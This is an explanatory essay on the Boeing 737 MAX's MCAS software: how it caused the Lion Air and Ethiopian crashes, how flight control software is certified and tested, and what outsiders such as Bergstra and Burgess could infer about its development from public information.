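# The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS: what could be inferred about the software process from public information

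## What was MCAS, and how did the two aircraft crash?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner, the fourth generation of the 737, which was first certified in the US in 1967. Airlines began flying the MAX in 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about eleven minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed within minutes of leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. On both flights, a false sensor reading activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which kept tilting the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

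People outside Boeing then began asking how anyone came to make software like this, and how much of the answer they could work out from public facts, without access to the code, the test records or the engineers. How much they could work out depends first on what the software did.

### The engines and the rule

The angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with AOA up to a critical angle, where the airflow separates from the wing and the wing stalls. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. For lasting adjustments they use stabilizer trim, which tilts the whole horizontal tail surface. They can adjust the trim using thumb switches on the control wheel that run an electric motor, or by hand with a wheel beside the thrust levers. In a well-trimmed aircraft, pilots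 don't need to apply force to the column.

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG), in reshaped housings. At a high angle of attack, these housings produce lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which tips the nose further up. A pilot already pulling back feels the column get lighter, which makes it easier to pull too far near the stall. US certification rules do not allow this. Section 25.255 of the federal airworthiness standards requires the force on the column to keep rising as the manoeuvre gets tighter, and section 25.143 covers controllability in general.

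According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the Lion Air crash, Boeing's early tests and analysis showed that the new engines would probably keep the column forces from meeting these two rules. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System, which already moved the stabilizer automatically to help hold speed. The second reason KNKT gives is that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

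### What the software did

MCAS was a control law, a rule for turning sensor readings into commands, installed in both of the aircraft's flight control computers. Only one computer, the master, ran it on any given flight. The left computer was master after power-up, and the role then alternated from flight to flight. Each computer took its angle of attack from the vane on its own side of the nose, so MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two vanes at a time.

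MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps (the wing panels that extend for take-off and landing) were fully up, and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to sound. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number. Once the angle of attack fell below a reset threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its original position.

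According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, Boeing originally intended MCAS only for high-speed windup turns. In a windup turn, the pilot steadily tightens the turn, which increases the load on the wings. For this case, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed near the stall, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. Slow air pushes less on the tail, so the stabilizer must tilt further to have the same effect. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, decreasing to 0.65 degrees at high ones. The stabilizer's full nose-down travel from level is 4.2 degrees.

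MCAS moved the stabilizer about 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so a full low-speed command of 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds. A pilot could stop it at any moment by pressing the trim switch, but this also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS issued a new command. KNKT attributes this to an assumption that pilots would always use the switch to bring the aircraft completely back into trim. The FAA (2020), in a preliminary summary of its review of the aircraft, found that each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount regardless of its current position. The cycle ended once the measured angle fell, as it soon does in a real windup turn, but a broken vane can read high for the rest of the flight. According to KNKT, two uncorrected full commands were enough to reach the nose-down stop.

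On earlier 737s, pulling the column back cut off any electric nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that cutoff whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so pilots could no longer stop the movement with their most natural reaction to a sinking nose. With flaps up, MCAS also trimmed faster than the pilots could, because it used the trim motor's fast rate and their switches used the slow one. In the Lion Air flight recorder data, MCAS moved the stabilizer about 1.5 degrees nose-down in six seconds, and the captain then needed eight seconds to move it back 1.6 degrees.

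### The flight that survived

The events that led to the Lion Air crash began with maintenance. From 26 October 2018, the captain's speed and altitude displays on the aircraft, registered PK-LQP, failed several times. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left vane's sensor with one that a Florida repair shop had overhauled a year earlier. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. A test at installation should have exposed the error, but the engineer kept no record of the values, and the photographs he later gave investigators as proof of the test were of another aircraft.

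That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as flight 043 and had nearly all the problems it would have the next morning. A vane on the 737 sends its readings to the stall-warning computer and to the air data unit, which corrects the speed and altitude readings and also sends data to the flight control computer. One bad vane can therefore set off alarms that seem unrelated. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column to warn of a stall, started and ran for 96 minutes. The displays also showed messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

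The captain compared his display with the first officer's and the standby instruments, concluded that his own was wrong, and handed over control. After the flaps came up, the trim began running nose-down. When this had happened three times, the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that the problem was a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim motor. A few minutes later he restored the power, but the nose-down trimming started again almost at once. He cut the power again, left it off, and flew to Jakarta trimming with the hand wheel.

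A third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. Even with his help, the crew took 12 activations and about three minutes and 40 seconds to reach the right procedure. KNKT thinks it mattered that this captain had talked with the engineer about the sensor before departure.

In the maintenance log he reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light about the feel of the controls, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. He mentioned trim running in the wrong direction in a separate safety report, but he filed it outside office hours, and the airline's safety department had not processed it before the aircraft's next flight.

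### Lion Air flight 610

Flight 610 took off at about 06:20 local time on 29 October. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted, and the disagreement messages followed. The crew also got a take-off configuration warning when the aircraft was already leaving the ground, and later a low-airspeed alert while both displays showed more than 300 knots. An alert that the two vanes disagreed would have been the most useful, but a separate software fault prevented this aircraft from showing it.

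The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return and got no reply. The captain called for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, which are the first steps of the procedure and which pilots must know by heart. The first officer did not perform them and needed several minutes to find the checklist.

When the flaps reached the up position, two minutes into the flight, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. A unit is one degree of stabilizer movement, and zero is the nose-down stop. The captain ordered the flaps out again, which deactivated MCAS. About two minutes later the flaps went back up, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed its nose-down commands. For more than five minutes the captain countered each one with the trim switch and mostly brought the setting back above 5 units. He never told the first officer how much he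 was trimming. The first officer was reading the checklist aloud and talking to air traffic controllers, who gave the flight eight heading changes after hearing that it had a flight control problem.

At 06:30:48 the captain asked him to take over. The flight recorder data that KNKT published show what followed.

| Command begins | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest setting (units) | Pull on the column |
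|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 06:31:53 | until the recording stopped | none | not given | not given |

The pull on the control column peaked at 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for short periods with both hands. By then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and the recording ended at 06:31:54.

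KNKT criticises both pilots' teamwork and found earlier notes of handling difficulties in the first officer's training record. The first contributing factor it lists is the set of assumptions about pilots' reactions used in the design. Both judgements seem fair. The captain had not diagnosed the problem, but he kept the aircraft level for as long as he trimmed fully. The first officer used the same switch in short presses, and each press also started the five-second countdown to the next MCAS command.

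### What pilots could look up

Neither the flight crew manual nor the training for pilots moving over from older 737s covered MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out in 2016, arguing that it worked in the background, that crews should not expect to encounter it in normal flying, and that existing procedures would deal with a malfunction. The FAA agreed.

The existing procedure was the runaway stabilizer checklist, which ends with using the cutout switches and which 737 pilots already had to know from memory. KNKT objected that an MCAS malfunction does not look like a runaway, which is continuous. MCAS ran for some seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed against it, and then did nothing for five seconds. On flight 610, the shaking column and the speed messages pointed the crew towards the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which they spent the flight on.

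Investigators reproduced the same fault in Boeing's engineering simulator in December 2018. The aircraft stayed controllable as long as the crew countered with the trim switches. After two full MCAS commands with no correction, one participant described the column as "too heavy".

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

By March 2019, pilots had more guidance. On 6 November 2018, Boeing had issued a bulletin warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause uncommanded nose-down trim. A day later, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised runaway stabilizer procedure. Regulators elsewhere, including Ethiopia's, passed on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

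The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) puts the crash at 05:44 UTC, 28 nautical miles south-east of Addis Ababa airport. According to KNKT's summary of the bureau's early findings, the take-off roll was normal and the two angle-of-attack vanes agreed. Shortly after take-off, the left vane's reading went to 74.5 degrees, for a reason that investigators still dispute, while the right reached 15.3. The stick shaker started, and the left-hand speed and altitude readings diverged from those on the right. The crew engaged the autopilot, which prevented MCAS from acting. After the autopilot disengaged, the flight recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands.

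The pilots countered the MCAS commands with the trim switches. They then followed the bulletin's instructions, going through the runaway stabilizer checklist and moving the stabilizer trim cutout switches to cutout. This left only the hand wheel for trimming, and they found that manual trim was not working. Only three of the four MCAS commands moved the stabilizer, as would be expected if one came while the motor had no power.

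In its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the bureau gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, which was acting on a false reading. AeroInside reproduces the wording in *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected to parts of the report. It called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months before the crash. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, it also argued that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered.

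Flight 043 shows that recovery was possible in principle, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the crew had good instruments on one side, a third pilot in the cockpit, and a hand wheel that worked after they cut power to the electric trim. KNKT identifies three ways to break the cycle: trimming all the way back every time, using the cutout switches and then the wheel, or leaving the electric trim alone so that MCAS never resets. Few pilots would have thought of the third, especially with the nose dropping. The Ethiopian crew tried the second but could not complete it.

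### Requirement, design and implementation errors

Software can contribute to a crash in several ways, and which one occurred affects what anyone can infer from the crash about how people wrote the software.

A requirement error means that someone asked the software to do the wrong thing, or failed to ask for something it should do. The repeated nose-down command is an example. Suppose a requirement says that five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch, the software must command another nose-down movement if the angle of attack is still high, but sets no limit on the total movement. Code that implements this requirement perfectly will drive the stabilizer to its stop.

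The design chosen to meet the requirements contained an error. MCAS depended on the angle of attack, and the aircraft had two vanes to measure it, but MCAS used only one and had no second reading to compare it against.

An implementation error, or coding error, means that the code does not meet its requirements. Any example for MCAS has to be invented, such as a programmer misreading a table and letting the code command 2.5 degrees at high Mach numbers, where the requirements allow 0.65. Testing against the requirements ought to catch this error, but the repeated command would pass the same tests because the requirements specify the repetition.

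The first two kinds overlap. Using a single vane is a design choice for the engineers who lay out the system, but by the time it reaches a programmer it has probably become a requirement that the flight control computer read the angle of attack from the air data unit on its own side.

The people who specified MCAS and the people who programmed it may have worked for different companies. Boeing's part is well documented. It decided that the MAX needed MCAS, set the limit at 0.6 degrees and later at 2.5, assessed the hazards and proposed what pilots should read about it. Who wrote the code is less well documented. Press accounts generally credit the flight control computer and its software to Rockwell Collins, an avionics firm that became part of Collins Aerospace in 2018, working to Boeing's requirements. If so, the programmers would have received both the repeated command and the use of a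 single vane as instructions from Boeing.

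## How is flight control software developed, and what counts as a flaw in the process?

Before anyone writes flight control code, other engineers decide what the aircraft has to do, how dangerous each failure would be, and which tasks to give to a computer. Two industry guidelines cover the whole process. ARP4754A, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems, down to the requirements that a software team receives. DO-178, from the US aviation standards body RTCA, covers the software from there. Neither is law. A manufacturer offers to follow them, and the regulator accepts this as a way to show that a design meets the safety rules.

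Both guidelines describe development assurance, which is planned work to give confidence that requirements, design and code are free of dangerous errors. No one can test a complex system in every situation, so regulators also look at how it was developed. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing chose to meet the objectives of ARP4754A for the MAX. An FAA issue paper, which records how the agency and a manufacturer settle a certification question, set out the methods for doing so.

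### From the aircraft to the code

MCAS came from a requirement on the whole aircraft, which had to meet the rules on column force. For a function like this, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways it could fail, such as failing to activate when needed or activating when not needed, and rate how serious each would be. According to KNKT's findings, as AirInsight quotes them, Boeing rated unintended MCAS movement of the stabilizer as "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres expected in ordinary flight.

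Hampton and Daniels (2021), in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*, an article in the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, describe the basis for this rating. Boeing tried a stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees in a simulator and found no significant handling difficulty. The rating also relied on an assumption about how pilots would respond. The NTSB later expressed concern that the accident crews had not responded as Boeing, following FAA guidance, had assumed.

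The rating affects all the later work. For hardware, it limits how often the failure may happen. The limit for a major failure is once in 100,000 flight hours, which a single device can usually achieve, according to Hampton and Daniels. Stricter limits usually require duplicate components. The rating also determines how thoroughly engineers must look for possible failures. KNKT found that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, which traces what happens if each part fails, or a fault tree analysis, which starts from a bad outcome and works back to the failures that could cause it.

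Failure-rate calculations don't suit software, because code doesn't wear out and wrong code gives the same wrong answer whenever the same inputs occur. Engineers therefore assign software an assurance level, which determines how much work must go into developing and checking it. The levels below are from RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (DO-178B, 1992).

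| Level | Worst failure the software could cause | What that means | Code coverage required in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to a safe landing | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Statement coverage |
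| D | Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or some extra work for the crew | None |
| E | No effect | No effect on safety | None; the guideline does not apply |

Next, engineers write the system requirements. For MCAS, these had to cover the conditions for activation, the table of stabilizer limits, and the response to the pilot's trim switch. Validation means making sure that these are the right requirements, and verification means checking the finished product against them. ARP4754A covers both, but DO-178 deals almost entirely with verification. The software team takes the system requirements as given and doesn't have to decide whether the aircraft ought to behave as Boeing has asked. If programmers have to add a requirement, they must report it to the people doing the safety assessment.

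For MCAS, Boeing made this handover to Rockwell Collins, according to a Washington Post story carried by The Gazette that drew on messages between Boeing and its customers.

The FAA Technical Advisory Board's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an expert panel's report on the redesigned MCAS, describes how Boeing and Collins shared the work after the crashes. At first, Boeing supplied requirements as diagrams in a modelling language, and Collins added the detail needed to write code from them. Boeing later had to write more general requirements and show that they traced to the diagrams. This seems worthwhile because a diagram can specify exactly what to build without explaining its purpose, which makes a mistake in the diagram hard to notice.

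The links between these documents are called traceability. Each piece of code should lead back to a software requirement and from there to a system requirement, and the links should also work in reverse. Engineers can then find code that no requirement covers and requirements that nobody has implemented. If someone raises a limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, the links should also lead back to any hazard rating that assumed 0.6.

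Once the design is complete, a system safety assessment is supposed to show that it meets the targets set by the hazard ratings. Meanwhile, auditors review samples of the software work in four stages: the plans, the design and code, the tests, and the final records. The FAA does not always attend. Hampton and Daniels say that for level C software from an established supplier such as Rockwell Collins, Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf would have overseen the work, without the agency taking part directly.

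### The revision and level that applied to MCAS

Programmers almost certainly wrote the original MCAS software under revision B of DO-178, although the evidence is indirect. The FAA (2022) reviewed the records of the revised software against revision B, and the FAA Technical Advisory Board found Collins's processes consistent with it. Since Collins was still using B in 2020, it is very unlikely to have used C a few years earlier on the same computer. RTCA published revision C in December 2011, but the FAA recognised it only in 2013, after Boeing had applied to certify the MAX. The FAA also lets companies keep modifying older software under the revision they started with.

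Bergstra and Burgess (2020) assumed revision C in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*. This barely affects their argument, because both revisions have the same five levels and the same coverage rules.

The level of the original software is less certain. Bergstra and Burgess inferred from published reports that it was B, the level for hazardous failures. Hampton and Daniels give C, the level for failures rated "major". The Technical Advisory Board says that Collins developed the revised software to level A and that this was an increase in rigour, so the original level was presumably lower. Level C fits the rating KNKT describes, but that rating covered only the normal flight envelope, and Boeing may have rated the same failure more severely outside it.

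### What test coverage can and cannot show

Under DO-178, testers write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran, which is called structural coverage. If some code never ran, a test may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

Here is an invented example, simplified from the conditions that activated MCAS. Suppose the code moves the stabilizer nose-down whenever this trigger is true:

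flaps up AND autopilot off AND AOA above limit

Level C requires statement coverage, which means that the tests must run every instruction. A single test with all three conditions true would do, because it runs the command to the stabilizer. Level B requires decision coverage, so the trigger as a whole must come out true at least once and false at least once. That takes two tests. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

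| Test | Flaps up | Autopilot off | AOA above limit | Stabilizer moves nose-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes |
| 2 | false | true | true | no |
| 3 | true | false | true | no |
| 4 | true | true | false | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the flaps, so the flaps must account for the different result. Comparing test 1 with tests 3 and 4 shows the same for the autopilot and the angle of attack. These four of the eight possible combinations of true and false give full MC/DC. If a programmer typed OR for one of the ANDs, or left out the autopilot condition, at least one of the four tests would fail.

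None of the tests covers a faulty sensor. Suppose the aircraft is flying at an angle of attack of 4 degrees and its vane reads 21 degrees too high, as one on the Lion Air aircraft did. The code receives 25 degrees. If the limit is lower than that, the situation matches test 1, where the requirements call for pushing the nose down, so code that does this passes. Each test also checks a single moment, so none of them shows what happens when the trigger condition is met again five seconds after the pilot has trimmed.

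If the engineers had required a fourth condition, that the two vanes agree, full MC/DC would have needed a fifth test, in which the vanes disagree and the stabilizer stays still. Without that requirement, the code has only three conditions, and four tests cover all of it. Testers can measure coverage only of conditions that are in the code, so even 100 per cent coverage at level A doesn't show whether the requirement was right.

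DO-178B calls for some tests with abnormal inputs, such as values outside the permitted range, but these would not necessarily have helped here. The FAA explains that the aircraft's air data unit can detect a break or short in a vane's wiring and then stops marking the reading as valid. A bent or badly calibrated vane has intact wiring, so the flight control computer receives its reading marked as valid, like any other.

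Finding this kind of error requires someone to look beyond the code and ask what else could go wrong in the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended tests for unexpected effects across systems, including cases where pilots do not respond as the designers assumed, such as when a crew fails to use trim to counter the fault.

The redesign again showed the limits of checking software against its requirements. In May 2019 the Technical Advisory Board examined the software records and had no findings against the development process. The records gave it "a high level of confidence that the software implements the required behavior". But the board had assumed that the system requirements were complete and final, so its conclusion about the software could be right even though the requirements still needed work. After a more detailed safety analysis, Boeing changed the requirements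 to add cross-checks and redundancy, and Collins put the new requirements through its software process.

### How often are the requirements to blame?

There is no dependable figure for how often software failures in aviation come from requirements rather than code, so someone outside Boeing can't start from a known rate and adjust it for what is known about MCAS. Engineers often say that when certified flight software contributes to an accident, the requirements are usually at fault. That is plausible, because developers following DO-178 put so much work into catching code that departs from its requirements, but it is a judgement based on a small number of accidents.

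This is difficult partly because companies correct most coding errors before release and don't publish them, and partly because people label the same error differently. For example, the Lion Air aircraft lacked an alert that should have warned the pilots that the vanes disagreed. The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019) attributes the missing alert to a "software bug". The Technical Advisory Board calls it a "requirements issue", but a few lines later asks why the implementation did not meet the design requirements.

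The same confusion occurs outside aviation. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Britain's health secretary blamed a "computer algorithm failure" in 2018 for missed invitations to breast screening. The final report attributed the problem to a mismatch between how the service's specifications expressed age and how the computer system defined it, which could be classed as either a software flaw or a specification flaw.

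Heavy checking doesn't guarantee that the code is right, either. Bernardi and colleagues also cite a bug in DynamoDB, an Amazon database, that got through design reviews, code reviews and testing. The DO-178 process gives some reason to suspect the requirements first, but we can't tell from it how strongly to suspect them.

### Process flaws and the three cases

The errors described so far are in the product: a wrong requirement, an unsuitable design or faulty code. A process flaw is a development step that people omitted or did badly, whether or not a defect resulted. A reviewer who signs off test results without reading them has created a process flaw even if the code turns out to be perfect. A team can also carry out every step properly and still deliver a defect that the steps weren't designed to catch, so a crash caused by software doesn't prove that anyone departed from the process.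 Even when there is a process flaw, it may not have contributed to the crash. For example, a mistake in testing the landing gear software would be a process flaw with no bearing on MCAS.

Bergstra and Burgess apply this idea to the MAX using only public statements. Their method, Promise Theory, describes a system through what each person or component promises to the others. Their first paper, *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2019), distinguishes a fault, where a component can't keep its promise, from a flaw, where the promise itself doesn't suit the goal. This is close to the difference between an implementation error and a requirement error. In it, they say the affair may count as a software problem "if only because" Boeing's solution was a software upgrade. That reason is weak, because MCAS was itself a software solution to a problem with the shape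 of the engine housings, which wasn't a software problem.

In their second paper, Bergstra and Burgess set a stricter test. They say software played a role if and only if three conditions hold. The first is that regulators could not recertify the MAX unchanged under the same type rating as the NG, which would mean something is wrong with the aircraft. A type rating is the qualification a pilot needs to fly a given type. The second is that regulators could not certify a MAX with MCAS disabled, even under a new type rating. If they could, Boeing might remove MCAS. The third condition concerns how people developed the software, and they offer three alternatives for it.

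In case (a), people did not follow the prescribed process, and following it would have produced a different algorithm or different software. The important points are that they judged MCAS adequate on insufficient grounds and that following the process properly could have exposed this. Suppose Boeing's rules required engineers to reassess the hazard whenever a limit changed, and nobody did so when the limit rose to 2.5 degrees. If a reassessment would have led to a lower limit or a second sensor, that would be case (a). Bergstra and Burgess add that such a flaw "may but need not explain the accidents".

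In case (b), people followed the process faultlessly, but it let through an error that a few relatively small changes could fix. Suppose the rules told engineers to assess one MCAS command at a time. Engineers who followed them would miss the danger of repeated commands, although limiting the repetition might take only a modest change. Investigators would then have to find out why neither the process nor certification caught the error.

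In case (c), people again followed the process without error, but MCAS does not solve the engineering problem, and no redesign is guaranteed to. Perhaps no software that moves the stabilizer could make the MAX handle like the NG and also stay safe when its sensors fail. The process would then have a deeper flaw, because a team could complete every step without learning that the task was impossible.

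Bergstra and Burgess looked for flaws of type (a) because they saw no reason to assume (b) and had no way to establish (c). The Joint Authorities Technical Review had already reported departures from both ARP4754A and Boeing's own instructions.

Their second condition has some official support. The FAA says the handling rules prevent Boeing from removing MCAS without a comparable replacement. This concerns compliance, not whether flying without MCAS is dangerous. In a limited simulator session, the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted no unsafe conditions in high-speed windup turns with MCAS inoperative.

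The condition seems too strong for an "only if" test, though. If regulators had been willing to certify the MAX without MCAS, software would still have pushed the nose down on both flights, but under this test it would have played no role. The condition is better read as a reason why Boeing had to repair MCAS rather than delete it.

A harder problem for the three cases is deciding what "the process" includes. If it means only the work covered by DO-178, then a supplier that received the repeated command as a requirement and coded it exactly may have done everything right, which would suggest case (b). If it also includes Boeing's hazard assessment and its work under ARP4754A, the same events could be case (a), because someone at Boeing may have skipped a step before the supplier saw the requirement. Bergstra and Burgess seem to intend the wider meaning, since they allow that a properly followed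 process might have produced different requirements. But the only standard they name is DO-178C, which applies after Boeing has set the system requirements. The wider meaning is more useful for MCAS because Boeing, rather than the supplier, made the decisions that mattered most.

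## What information was public, and when?

Bergstra and Burgess dated their second paper 17 January 2020. By then Boeing had told airlines what MCAS was, engineers had talked anonymously to the Seattle Times and the New York Times, and KNKT and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had published findings drawn from Boeing's documents. Three bodies with legal powers to demand more information had not yet reported: the US House transportation committee, the Transportation Department's inspector general, and the Justice Department.

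The table lists the main disclosures in order, with the access behind each one.

| Date | What came out | Access behind it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Boeing's bulletin on false sensor readings, then a message to airlines naming MCAS | Full inside knowledge, with Boeing choosing what to disclose |
| 28 November 2018 | KNKT's preliminary report on Lion Air | Flight data recorder, maintenance records |
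| 17 March 2019 | Seattle Times article on Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS | Unnamed engineers who had worked on the analysis or read it |
| 4 April 2019 | Ethiopian preliminary report | Flight recorders |
| 1 June 2019 | New York Times article on the late expansion of MCAS | Current and former Boeing and FAA staff, some unnamed |
| 26 September 2019 | NTSB safety recommendations | Boeing's safety assessment |
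| 11 October 2019 | Joint Authorities Technical Review | Certification files, briefings from Boeing and the FAA |
| 18 October 2019 | A Boeing technical pilot's messages from 2016 | Messages Boeing had given to investigators |
| 25 October 2019 | KNKT's final report | Both flight recorders, Boeing documents, simulator sessions |
| 23 December 2019 | First paper by Bergstra and Burgess | Public statements only |
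| 9 January 2020 | More than 100 pages of Boeing's internal messages | Messages Boeing had given to Congress |
| 17 January 2020 | Second paper by Bergstra and Burgess | Public statements only |
| July 2020 | Inspector general's timeline of the certification | FAA and Boeing records, interviews |
| 16 September 2020 | House committee's final report | About 600,000 pages of records, some two dozen interviews |
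| 18 November 2020 | FAA's final summary of its return-to-service review | Records of the redesigned software |
| 7 January 2021 | Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department | A criminal investigation, with facts that Boeing admitted |
| February 2021 | Inspector general's report on FAA oversight | FAA and Boeing records, interviews |
| December 2022 | Ethiopian final report | Flight recorders, Boeing documents |
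| May 2026 | Trial of an airline's fraud suit against Boeing | Testimony and exhibits |

### Who had seen what

Boeing knew the most about MCAS and decided how much to publish. In its bulletin of 6 November 2018, it described what a false angle-of-attack reading could do but did not name MCAS. Four days later, it named MCAS in a message to airlines and said that the function worked with the flaps up. On 4 April 2019, Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, acknowledged that false readings had activated MCAS on both accident flights.

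Much of what the public knew in 2019 about Boeing's safety analysis came from Dominic Gates, the Seattle Times' aerospace reporter. His sources asked not to be named, so readers could not judge how close they had been to the work. He presented his findings to Boeing and the FAA before the second crash and published them a week after it. Official reviews later confirmed his main points, including the increased limit on stabilizer movement and MCAS's repeated commands. The New York Times also reported that some test pilots, engineers and regulators had not known about the increase. Both papers' sources discussed hazard ratings and certification but said almost nothing about writing or testing code.

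Accident investigators start with the flight recorders, which show what the stabilizer did but not why anyone specified that behavior. The two preliminary reports go little further. KNKT's final report, the NTSB's recommendations and the Joint Authorities Technical Review are much better evidence about development, because the investigators and reviewers had Boeing's hazard assessments and could ask Boeing and the FAA to explain them.

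The internal messages got more attention but contain less about software. Most came from technical pilots, who worked on manuals, training and simulators. In the best-known exchange, Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, told a colleague that MCAS was behaving wildly in a simulator. The batch that Boeing released in January 2020 is also largely about simulators and training. These messages are good evidence of how badly some employees wanted to avoid simulator training for pilots, but the public saw only messages that Boeing or Congress had selected.

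The House committee could issue subpoenas, and it focused on management decisions and the FAA's practice of delegating work to Boeing employees. The inspector general looked mainly at the FAA. In its agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training about how MCAS worked. The FAA's summary has the most information about the software process, but it covers the version of MCAS written after the crashes.

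### What the outsiders lacked and what they left out

Bergstra and Burgess were most bothered that no account from Boeing's software engineers had reached the press. They had emails from test pilots, which they call "tabloid gossip", and the testimony of a factory whistleblower. They would rather have known whether the engineers thought the MAX could be certified without MCAS, and how the engineers decided what to do with two vanes, but they write that "we have no clue" on these points.

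In June 2019 Bloomberg quoted Mark Rabin, a former Boeing software engineer, on the company's use of cheaper contractors to write code. Boeing replied that those contractors had not worked on MCAS. So one software engineer had spoken publicly, but not about MCAS, and in January 2020 nobody outside the companies could have inferred much more about how MCAS was developed.

Bergstra and Burgess could have avoided other gaps. Neither the 51 references in their first paper nor the 29 in their second include KNKT's final report or the Joint Authorities Technical Review, although both reports had been free to read for about three months when the second paper appeared. The papers draw instead on press articles, websites and academic commentary, including a Business Insider timeline of the Lion Air flight.

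This led to some errors. In the first paper, Bergstra and Burgess say they found no text explaining in any detail how MCAS was supposed to work, and they describe it as active with the flaps down. Boeing had told airlines in 2018 that it was active with the flaps up, not down, and KNKT's report had said the same. The second paper quotes a website that describes the flap condition correctly but traces MCAS to section 25.203, the rule on stall characteristics, which is not one of the two rules KNKT names. The second paper also mentions only a "hazardous" rating, although The Seattle Times had reported that rating for an extreme manoeuvre and a "major" rating for normal flight.

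Bergstra and Burgess wrote that outsiders could not determine whether people had departed from the prescribed process. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had already answered that question for Boeing's system-level work, but nobody outside knew the answer for the programmers and testers.

The two authors were studying a public debate. They say that people increasingly have to reason about technology from incomplete, non-technical and sometimes invalid information, and that this needs its own methods. But the official reports were also public, so the method did not require leaving them out.

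### Statements as promises

In Promise Theory, a promise is a statement of intent with a maker, a recipient, content and a scope (the others who know about it). Bergstra and Burgess restate the whole MAX debate as promises, and treat their own claims as promises to the reader. In one example, Boeing promises the FAA that MCAS is not meant to prevent stalls, and nobody else is in scope. Anyone can assess whether a promise has been kept and trust its maker more or less as a result.

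In December 2019 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader said that Boeing should recall the aircraft and fix the engineering, because software was the wrong cure for a hardware defect. Bergstra and Burgess treat this as a promise that a change to the airframe would work, and add an unspoken promise that Nader knows enough about aircraft design to say so. A reader who doubts the second promise has a reason to discount the first. Benno Baksteen, a former president of the Dutch pilots' association, said on 13 March 2019 that there was no problem with the MAX. After that, Bergstra and Burgess stopped trusting him as a safety expert.

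In the second paper they also grade propositions on a scale of seven steps: false, very implausible, implausible, fifty/fifty, plausible, very plausible and true. They decline to use numbers because they have too little information to justify any. Their three main grades are these:

| Proposition | Grade |
|---|---|
| Regulators would certify a MAX without MCAS under the NG's type rating | Very implausible |
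| Regulators would certify a MAX without MCAS at all, perhaps under a new type rating | Implausible |
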